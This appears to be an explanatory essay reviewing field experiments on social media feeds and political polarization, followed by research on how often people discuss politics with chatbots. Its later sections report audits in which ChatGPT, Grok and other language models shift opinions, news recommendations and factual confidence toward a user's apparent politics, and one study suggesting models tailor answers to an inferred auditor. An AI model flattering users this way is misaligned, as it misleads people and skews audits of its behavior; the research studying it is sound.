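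Another experiment from the project removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds for three months, on the theory that inflammatory material spreads by resharing. Iyer reports that the proportion of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups filled most of the space. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Polarization did not change significantly, but participants became worse at recognizing recent news events, apparently because they had been learning some of their news from reshared posts.

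The three experiments differed greatly in how much they changed the political balance of people's Facebook feeds.

| Feed | From like-minded sources | From cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Usual feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |

The chronological feed lowered the share of like-minded content by less than 6 percentage points, and removing reshares lowered it by less than 3. Both changes also slightly reduced cross-cutting content. These experiments are reasonable tests of whether ranking or virality polarizes people, but weak tests of whether echo chambers do, because feeds stayed almost as like-minded as before. Nearly all of the 2020 experiments' evidence on echo chambers comes from the one by Nyhan and colleagues.

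### Leaving the platforms

Allcott and colleagues made a much bigger change by removing the feed entirely. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the remaining five weeks. Asking both groups to deactivate gave them a similar experience of the study, so neither group was much more likely to drop out or to guess what answers the researchers wanted.

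Most people who agreed to stay off the platform did so. About 90% of participants ordinarily used it on a given day, compared with 15–20% of the group that was supposed to stay away, a reduction of about 83%. Allcott and colleagues adjusted their estimates for those who came back. For example, if polarization fell by 0.025 SD in a group that cut its use by 83%, the estimated effect of staying away completely would be 0.025 / 0.83, or about 0.030 SD.

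The researchers' measure of affective polarization covered people's views of each party's supporters and candidates, and how smart they thought its members were. Leaving Facebook reduced it by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to just below zero. Leaving Instagram reduced it by an estimated 0.030 SD, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.003. The Facebook result would barely have been significant at the 5% level if it had been the only outcome tested, and it was not significant after the team adjusted for their other outcomes, as their preregistered plan required. For issue polarization, they could rule out effects beyond ±0.04 SD on either platform.

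Whether 0.03 SD is negligible depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues call it small next to the long-term trend, citing an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, five weeks away from Facebook would have undone about a year and a half of growth. That would be impressive if the effect were real and lasted, but it could also have been close to zero. The data do rule out that quitting Facebook for a few weeks before an election makes the typical volunteer much less partisan.

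Some other outcomes did change. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on a test of recent news, and an index of their political participation fell by 0.167 SD, mostly because they posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. They may also have become better at spotting false stories and less inclined to vote for Donald Trump, though neither result met the preregistered threshold. An April 2025 working paper on the same experiment, summarized in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. Because the experiment could detect effects this small, its null results on polarization are harder to dismiss as a failure of measurement.

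### Removing political ads

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's most recent experiment, which studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, the researchers replaced all the political ads in some users' feeds with other ads. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the political ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data about voters.

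The advertising experiment was also partly a test of like-minded content, because campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, showing Biden ads to Democrats and Trump ads to Republicans. Nearly half of the presidential ads asked for donations, while about a quarter were meant to persuade. The effects on polarization were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers could rule out any larger than 0.043 standard deviations.

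The change was modest for most people. The median Facebook user in the control group saw about nine political ads a week, and the median Instagram user saw about two. One percent of the Facebook users saw at least 175 a week, but they were too few to affect the average much. Another paper from the project, also published in 2026, examined coordinated networks of deceptive accounts and found that they reached at least 37 million US Facebook users. It measured how far their content spread, not whether it changed anyone's attitudes.

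### Why attitudes barely moved

Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for their null results. The simplest is that politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. Treated participants saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 6.9% of those were political, the median share for all users, they lost

51 × 0.069 ≈ 3.5

political posts a day. The estimate is rough, but an intervention that sounds drastic when described as a one-third cut in like-minded content may have removed only a handful of political posts a day.

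Facebook also supplies only a small part of the information most people get. The deactivation experiment supports this explanation. Participants in the control group reported getting political information about 26 times a week from outlets such as television, radio and online news and from friends and family. Those who left Facebook reported getting it only about once a week less (4%). These are self-reports, and people don't remember well where they heard things. But if the estimates are roughly right, a person who gives up Facebook in October of an election year still gets political information several times a day.

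The team's third suggestion is that persuasion is difficult, especially in a bitter presidential campaign when most people have already made up their minds. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot test it because they all took place during the same campaign. Opinions also seem not to have been completely fixed, since about 20% of the deactivation experiment's control group reported voting differently from how they had said in September that they intended to.

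Finally, reducing like-minded content may not have the opposite effect of increasing it. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced it, and they note that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease depolarizes them. This could happen because people keep what they have already learned. Someone who has spent ten years reading that the other party is corrupt will not forget it because they read it less often for one autumn. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, about a later experiment on X, notes that the Meta studies could not determine whether earlier exposure to the algorithm had already shaped people's views. The possible asymmetry matters for predictions about chatbots because when someone starts using a sycophantic chatbot, it increases the agreement they encounter.

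In Guess and colleagues' experiment, participants' friends still had ordinary feeds, so the algorithm influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Iyer includes this among the researchers' own caveats. If everyone's feed had become chronological at once, people might have posted different things. None of the experiments could measure this kind of spillover.

### What Meta and the press made of the results

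Among American adults who volunteered in the fall of 2020, changing one person's feed for up to three months had no detectable average effect on that person's polarization. Where the team reported limits on the size of the effect, they were about 0.1 SD or less for most measures. Several popular remedies, such as chronological feeds and more politically balanced ones, therefore look unpromising as quick fixes.

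Meta's interpretation went further. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, described the individual experiments fairly accurately and even mentioned that removing reshares had reduced people's knowledge of the news. But in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), he wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes the statement hard to dispute, since hardly anyone thinks Facebook is the only cause. The larger problem is that the experiments tested whether certain changes would reduce polarization within weeks among people who already used the platforms, not what had caused existing polarization.

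Stroud told the Wall Street Journal that Clegg's summary was "not the statement we would make", as Just Security's *The Meta Studies* recounts. Wagner also thought that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release its statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

Headline writers were often less careful than Clegg. Politico's headline was "New studies: Facebook doesn't make people more partisan", and Political Wire's *Study Suggests Social Media Doesn't Fuel Polarization* (2023) extended the conclusion from two platforms to social media in general. The Political Wire post itself quoted a much better summary from the Washington Post, which said the results cast doubt on whether Meta's options for discouraging virality and engagement would substantially affect people's political beliefs.

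Critics of Meta sometimes erred in the other direction by understating the changes. Just Security described the interventions as "subtle adjustments", although one cut like-minded content by a third and another removed every reshared post. Even the title of Nyhan and colleagues' paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, is broader than their experiment. They are more accurate in the abstract, where they write that reducing the prevalence of like-minded content during the 2020 election did not correspondingly reduce polarization.

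## What the 2020 null results leave open, and the experiments that found effects

The 2020 experiments mostly took something away from people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years. A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, turned the feed algorithm off for some users and on for others who had not been using it. Turning it on made people's political opinions more conservative, but turning it off had no detectable effect on them.

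### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Because users could switch feeds themselves, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

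Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The team could therefore test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
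| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved people by 0.02 SD, which was indistinguishable from zero. The reported P value for the second estimate implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so the data rule out an equal and opposite effect from switching the algorithm off.

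Neither switch changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, and both estimates were within 0.005 SD of zero. A study that measured only how people felt about the two parties would have found no political effect of X's algorithm. In the University of St.Gallen summary *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the team suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

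The index measures movement to the left or right, not polarization. But the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the parties grew further apart on these issues without disliking each other more. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two feeds by having several hundred participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic one. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%, while the share of liberal posts was only about one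 percentage point higher.

People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Because of these new follows, the chronological feeds of people who switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never did, so they would see more of these posts even without the algorithm.

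A long-time user of the algorithm has presumably been through the same process. Turning it off reorders the posts and removes those from strangers, but the user still follows the activists they found through the algorithm.

This mechanism is probably a better explanation of why opinions didn't move back than of why they moved in the first place. If the whole 0.12 SD shift had come from the 11.7% who followed any conservative account, those people would have had to move by about 1 SD on average. That is hard to believe, so much of the initial shift must have come from reading the posts themselves. The explanation also came after the result. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-directional.

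A more serious caveat is that participants had chosen their original feeds, so only switching within each group was random. People on the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the groups on such traits and still found the asymmetry, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. Someone who seeks out a chronological feed, for example, may want more control over what they read and may react differently when they lose it.

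### Why removing an influence may not show what it did

Suppose a user would have scored 50 on an attitude scale if they had never joined a platform. After five years on it they score 56, and after two months away they score 55. The platform's effect was 56 − 50 = 6 points, but an experiment that paid people to leave for two months would find a change of 55 − 56 = −1. The two figures would be equal in size only if people who left returned to the score they would have had without the platform.

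Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the language app Duolingo to illustrate the problem. If researchers made long-time users stop for a week, they would speak the language about as well as before, but it would be absurd to conclude that Duolingo hadn't taught them anything. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions.

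In 2020, Guess and colleagues gave people chronological feeds, much like the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off, and got the same null result. The two projects therefore don't conflict. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), though he attributes the difference mainly to the platforms' dynamics and business models. Meta's project didn't test switching the algorithm on, so nobody knows what effect that would have had on Facebook.

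However, hysteresis only makes the null results less informative, and doesn't turn them into evidence of harm. A person who never learned any Spanish from Duolingo would also speak it no worse after a week without the app. To show that an influence matters, researchers have to compare people with and without it, for example by introducing it to people who haven't had it.

Even the X experiment only partly does this. Everyone in it already used X at least several times a month, and people on the chronological feed may well have used the algorithmic feed before. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform.

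### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

The 2020 chronological-feed experiment may also have had an unusual control group. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. For part of the experiment, the control group saw feeds ranked by an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm instead of the ordinary one the experiment was meant to test.

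Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta on how often users viewed links to news articles. Starting on Election Day, November 3, the share of those views that went to untrustworthy news dropped by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency measures may have caused part of that gap.

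A rough calculation gives a sense of how large a part. The experiment lasted 91 days, of which 51 fell on or after November 3. Call the ordinary algorithm's level of untrustworthy content L and set the chronological feed's level at 100. If the measures caused the entire drop and people saw about the same amount each day, then

(40 × L + 51 × 0.76L) / 91 = 59.1,

which gives L ≈ 68. The ordinary algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The true figure could differ in either direction, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and because a surge of election rumors could have hidden some of the measures' effect. But on these numbers, the objection changes the size of the finding and not its direction.

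How much doubt the measures cast on the null results on polarization varies by experiment. They cast the most doubt on Guess and colleagues' result, because they changed the control group's ranked feed, while the chronological group had no ranked feed to change. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm polarizes people, a temporarily calmer version would have hidden some of that effect. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, both groups had ranked feeds, so the measures probably affected both and left the difference in how much like-minded content they saw largely intact. The deactivation experiment ended around Election Day, before most of the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. This reasoning is provisional, because the public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

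Guess and colleagues acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That caveat partly answers the objection, but it would not have told readers that the ranking system had changed during the experiment. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, argues that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and that this raises fundamental questions about how reliable the data are. "Fundamental" seems too strong for the deactivation experiment, but the complaint about disclosure is fair. The academics had to preregister their plans, while Meta was free to change what they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could in principle use this freedom to look better while researchers are watching.

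### When everyone's feed changes

The experiments on Facebook and X also missed spillovers, because participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the supply of posts would change too.

On a hypothetical platform, each user sees 10 hostile political posts a day, 6 from publishers and politicians and 4 passed on by friends. Friends pass on 0.4 hostile posts for every one they see. In an experiment, researchers cut the hostile posts from publishers and politicians in one user's feed by half. That user now sees 3 of those posts and still sees 4 from friends, for a total of 7, a drop of 30%.

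Now suppose the platform does the same to everybody. The friends see fewer hostile posts and so pass on fewer. The new number, x, satisfies

x = 3 + 0.4x,

so x = 5, a drop of 50%. Publishers and politicians may respond as well. If hostile posts no longer find an audience and publishers cut back until only 2 a day reach each user, x falls to about 3.3, a drop of 67%. The experiment on one user measured less than half of this.

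Spillovers can also counteract a change. Publishers might find new ways to provoke people that the platform's software doesn't recognize, or users might look for hostile posts elsewhere. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right that effects measured in individual-level experiments don't simply add up to the effect on a society, but that doesn't mean the true effect is larger.

These spillovers look weak when they pass through ordinary users, at least over a few weeks. In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), 2,000 people used one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed designed to maximize engagement showed them about 37% more outrage and political content than a chronological feed did before the election, and nearly 80% more after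 it. Participants came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. But their posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly, so their friends would have noticed little.

Spillovers through politicians and publishers are more plausible, because they have more to gain from an audience. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Frimer and others, who found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil posts had earned. People who had never used Twitter would still hear those politicians on the news.

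To capture such effects, researchers would have to randomize whole networks of friends, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no experiment that had done so. Other researchers have studied places that got internet access or social media at different times, an approach that captures spillovers within each place. These studies fairly consistently find more polarization, more support for populists and less trust after the technology arrives. They rely on the assumption that the timing was unrelated to other causes of polarization, which is hard to verify because a region that gets fast internet early may differ from its neighbors in many other ways.

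### Experiments that gave people new sources

Several experiments outside the Meta project did change attitudes, some by giving people sources they hadn't followed before. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports an experiment that recruited American Facebook users through ads in early 2018. Participants were randomly offered subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, while a control group got no offer. About half of each treatment group accepted at least one outlet, and 17,635 participants answered a final survey about two months later.

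People offered news outlets from the opposing side scored 0.03 SD lower on affective polarization than people offered outlets from their own side. Only about half of them subscribed, so the estimated effect on those who did was about twice as large, 0.06 SD, or roughly one degree on a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the parties. The estimated effect on their political opinions was precise and not detectably different from zero.

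The comparison is between two kinds of news, so it can't show by itself whether opposing news reduced polarization or like-minded news increased it. Levy's comparisons with the control group suggest that the difference came mostly from opposing news reducing polarization. He advises caution about these comparisons because people in the control group were more likely to complete the final survey.

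Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had just subscribed to than from like-minded ones. This is some of the best evidence for a filter bubble in Pariser's sense, though the algorithm probably responded in part to what people clicked.

Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) also exposed people to the other side. They paid Twitter users to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted messages from opposing politicians and commentators. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a pair of experiments like these as an example of conflicting findings, but Bail's team measured positions on issues, while Levy found an effect on feelings toward the parties, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The experiments also used different material, and a news article from an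 unfamiliar outlet may well irritate people less than a stream of posts by politicians they dislike.

### Experiments that removed a platform or hostile posts

Experiments in which people leave Facebook have had mixed results. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election, then randomly assigned some of them to do it. Deactivation reduced polarization, mainly in people's views on issues. The Meta project's much larger 2020 experiment found no such effect on issue polarization. Perhaps opinions were harder to move during a presidential campaign, or perhaps chance inflated the first estimate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention another deactivation experiment, in which hostility toward other groups increased.

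The clearest results come from experiments that changed how much hostile political content people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, and a language model scored each political post on eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, for one week the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. The extra posts agreed with the participant's own politics.

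On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Anger, measured by short surveys inside the feed, also changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, but these changes had faded by the final survey.

Adding and removing hostile posts had roughly equal and opposite effects, which shows that some effects of a feed can reverse within days. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lesson from X, because the two changes were very different in size. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or about 17, were hostile. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day, while the second increased it by 23%, or roughly 4. If the estimated effects are about right, each added post had a larger effect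 than each removed one. The confidence intervals are too wide to be sure of this, since one runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and the other from −4.79 to −0.17.

The same arithmetic helps explain why demoting like-minded sources on Facebook had so little effect. That change removed perhaps three or four political posts a day, most of them probably not hostile. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15, all hostile, and had selected participants whose feeds were political.

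Their experiment ended after a week, and the final survey came the next day, so it gives little evidence of how long the change in feelings would last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether something similar would work over a longer period. They assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual posts on their phones.

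Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler toward their own. Two alternatives had significant effects individually, one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 SD) and one that added articles from credible and politically varied news outlets (0.044 SD). Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, but its effect was not statistically distinguishable from that of doing both. None of the alternatives significantly affected empathy between the parties or support for partisan violence.

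An effect of 0.027 SD is nearly the same as the 0.031 SD the Meta project found when people left Facebook in 2020, although the Meta estimate did not count as significant. Yet the first experiment has been cited as evidence that feeds can be made less polarizing, and the second as evidence that Facebook hardly matters. Much of the apparent disagreement between positive and null results is likewise about whether a very small number is distinguishable from zero.

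Effects this small also make small experiments unreliable. A referee for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) warned before the Bluesky experiment began that it was designed to detect effects of 0.10 SD. The referee noted that field experiments on algorithms and attitudes typically find much smaller effects, with samples at least ten times as large. When an experiment can detect only large effects, a significant result is likely to be an overestimate. The results of Piccardi and colleagues only just passed the 5% threshold in the final survey, with P values of 0.035 and 0.036, so the true effects could easily be smaller than 2 degrees. The 1.5-degree effect in the larger experiment is reassuring on this point, although it is a change in the gap between the parties, not in warmth toward one of them.

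### What the positive results have in common

Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately built filter bubbles with YouTube-style recommendations and reported the result in their title, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Stray, Baker and colleagues group this work with other experiments on simulated platforms, which they consider inconclusive and perhaps a poor guide to real ones. Brief exposure can't fully explain the limited effects, though, because Piccardi and colleagues detected changes within a week, some of them inside the feed itself.

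Hostility is the most promising common factor. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed how much of it people saw, and so did one of the two successful feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A politically one-sided feed that contains little contempt for the other side gives people little reason to dislike their opponents more. But hostility doesn't explain every result. Levy reduced affective polarization with ordinary news outlets, and Facebook's chronological feed cut incivility without any detectable effect on polarization, perhaps because its other changes canceled out the benefit.

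Another common factor is a lasting change in where people get their information. Levy's participants subscribed to new outlets, Bail's followed a new account, and some of Gauthier's began following activists. A subscription keeps delivering material after the researchers' intervention ends, and people may pay more attention to a source they chose themselves. This factor helps predict whether attitudes will move but not in which direction, as the difference between Levy's and Bail's results shows.

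The experiments also differed in which outcomes changed. Hostile posts changed people's feelings toward the other party. Levy's news subscriptions also changed those feelings but not people's opinions, while X's algorithm changed opinions on issues in the news but not feelings toward the other party. None of these experiments reported how certain people were of their opinions.

Nyhan and colleagues could not say what would happen if people saw more like-minded material, because they only reduced it. Two other experiments come closer to an answer because they increased it. Levy offered people more news from their own side, which seems to have had little effect on how they felt about the parties, subject to his warning about the control group. Piccardi and colleagues added about four posts a day that agreed with people's politics and were hostile to democratic norms or the other party, and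 those people became measurably colder toward their opponents. On this limited evidence, agreement polarizes people's feelings mainly when it comes with hostility toward the other side.

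## Measuring exposure in chatbots: how often they agree with users on politics

In the available data, roughly 0.5% to 4% of chatbot conversations are about politics, and in most of those people want information or help with a task. When users reveal their politics, chatbots tend to shift their answers toward the users' views, though usually by less than the most quoted figures indicate.

### How much chatbot use is political

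The categories in OpenAI's usage research are too broad to show what share of ChatGPT conversations concern politics, news or morality. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* describes a study by OpenAI and Harvard in which people were seeking information in 24% of conversations, up from 14% a year earlier. That category includes recipes and shopping as well as elections. A question about whether the user wronged a friend would probably count as self-expression, along with greetings and role play.

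Anthropic publishes more detailed data on its chatbot, Claude. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, analyzes conversations from April and May 2026. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and ranked 66th among 189 topics. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

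Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots between 2023 and 2025. Much of the gap between this figure and Anthropic's probably comes from definitions. Zu counted anything that engaged with government or public power, including questions about how a benefit works and requests for help with a complaint to an agency, while Anthropic classified each conversation by its main topic. The conversations Zu studied also came from people who had agreed to release their logs or had shared their chats publicly, and who may not resemble other users.

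In the political conversations in Zu's data, people asked for information, drafts and summaries far more often than they gave opinions. Partisan language was concentrated in the small minority of exchanges that contained an explicit opinion. Practical requests, such as summarizing a court ruling, give a chatbot little to agree with.

These figures allow a rough estimate like the one for Facebook. Zu cites OpenAI's report that about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages each. If a conversation contains 2.5 user messages, the average in one public collection, each person has about 10 conversations a week. If 0.5% of those are political, a user has a political conversation about once every 20 weeks, and if 3.9% are, about once every two and a half weeks. The estimate combines data from different chatbots and years. Heavy users also pull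 the average up, so a typical user probably has fewer political conversations than this. The typical Facebook user in 2020 saw up to about ten like-minded political posts a day. A conversation surely gets more attention than a post, but it would need a much larger effect to make up for the difference in numbers.

Political use also rises when the stakes are high. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot use around the UK's 2024 general election. The AI Security Institute, where several of them work, reports that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots for answers. In the US, Free Systems estimates that primaries raised politics' share of Claude conversations by about 20% in the states that held them in May. Zu found that when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans expressed more opinions to chatbots, used more emotional language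 and took more extreme positions, though they did not talk politics with them much more often. Conversations outside the US showed no comparable change. Opportunities for political sycophancy may therefore cluster around elections, and a yearly average would understate how common they are at those times.

### What happens when a simulated user argues

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested how far ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a user's politics. They used a DeepSeek chatbot to play users with five political personas, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist. Each persona spoke in three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. The simulated users argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology, and the team repeated the conversations 100 times for each combination of persona and tone. The ChatGPT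 model was GPT-4o, released in 2024.

The most quoted result is that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. To measure agreement, the team told each simulated user to try to convince the chatbot. The simulated user ended the conversation with the code word GOODDRAGON if it judged that it had succeeded, or BADDRAGON if it judged that it never would. Across the 15 combinations of persona and tone, 50% to 98% of conversations ended in agreement.

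These figures include agreement with views that deserved it, so they are not rates of sycophancy. One conservative persona believed that elections should be secure, transparent and trusted by both parties, and one liberal persona believed that US elections were overwhelmingly secure. An impartial adviser could readily agree with both. The simulated user also judged for itself whether it had won, and it might have been convinced by a chatbot that only granted a few valid points. The code words provided no way to record an answer that took no side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats such answers as a kind of refusal.

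Bisbee and colleagues compare the rates with a coin toss, but a chatbot with fixed, moderate opinions could easily agree with more than 50% of statements like these. Grok's results are more telling because it ended up agreeing more than half the time with both sides of each issue. For example, it agreed with users who thought the electoral system was vulnerable to manipulation and with users who thought it was overwhelmingly secure. These views are hard to reconcile, so some of the agreement must have depended on who was asking.

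The team's second measure of agreement was how similar the chatbots' replies were in meaning to the messages they answered. A program turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the team calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 when the messages have nearly the same meaning. The replies resembled the messages they answered more than they resembled messages from other conversations by the same persona on the same topic. This shows that the replies were responsive, but not that they agreed, because a point-by-point rebuttal would also score high. Similarity rose by only 0.0016 per turn, so ten more turns would add 0.016 to typical scores of 0.70 to 0.79.

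### News sources and facts

The chatbots' news recommendations are easier to interpret. The team asked the chatbots for news sources and classified the outlets using ratings from AllSides, which rates media bias. If a chatbot ignored the user's politics, the two conservative personas together would receive about 40% of the recommendations of any type of outlet. With Grok, they received 95% of the recommendations of right-wing outlets, while the two liberal personas received 81% of those of left-wing outlets. ChatGPT also tailored its recommendations, but it suggested liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of users. This tailoring is close to a filter bubble in Pariser's sense, since the user never asked for sources from one side. How much it segregates people's exposure depends on how many follow the recommendations, which an audit with simulated users cannot measure.

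The chatbots adapted less on matters of fact. The team ended each session by asking the chatbot to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident people can be that the 2020 elections were secure, that global warming is man-made and that vaccines don't cause autism. The wording was always the same, so differences among personas reflect the preceding conversation. Both chatbots' ratings varied with the user's apparent ideology, but Grok's averages stayed at roughly 80 or above for every persona.

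ChatGPT's answers to open-ended questions differed clearly by the user's politics only on elections. When the team asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to more than 85% of centrist and liberal users and to about 60–70% of extreme conservatives. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT answered "no" almost every time, whoever was asking. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt more where they can hedge without spreading obvious misinformation.

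They also consider their estimates an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. Other audits make the user's politics even plainer. According to *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), studies of political sycophancy typically state the user's ideology outright.

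La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, describes an audit in which researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 language models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user whose politics weren't revealed. All 21 shifted toward the user's side, some much more than others. The answers differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. They left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view, but they weren't factually wrong.

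When the user's politics were unknown, 20 of the 21 models fell to the left of the scale's midpoint, some only slightly. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model may infer who is likely to ask it a political questionnaire and adjust its answers to suit that person. If it infers that the questioner is a left-leaning academic, some of the apparent left-wing bias in these results may be sycophancy.

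### The same test on real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues looked for similar behavior in WildChat, a public collection that includes about 838,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT. People rarely state their politics in these conversations. In several hundred thousand of them, the team found 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. The team therefore inferred people's leanings from 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". They scored each user's language and ChatGPT's replies from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

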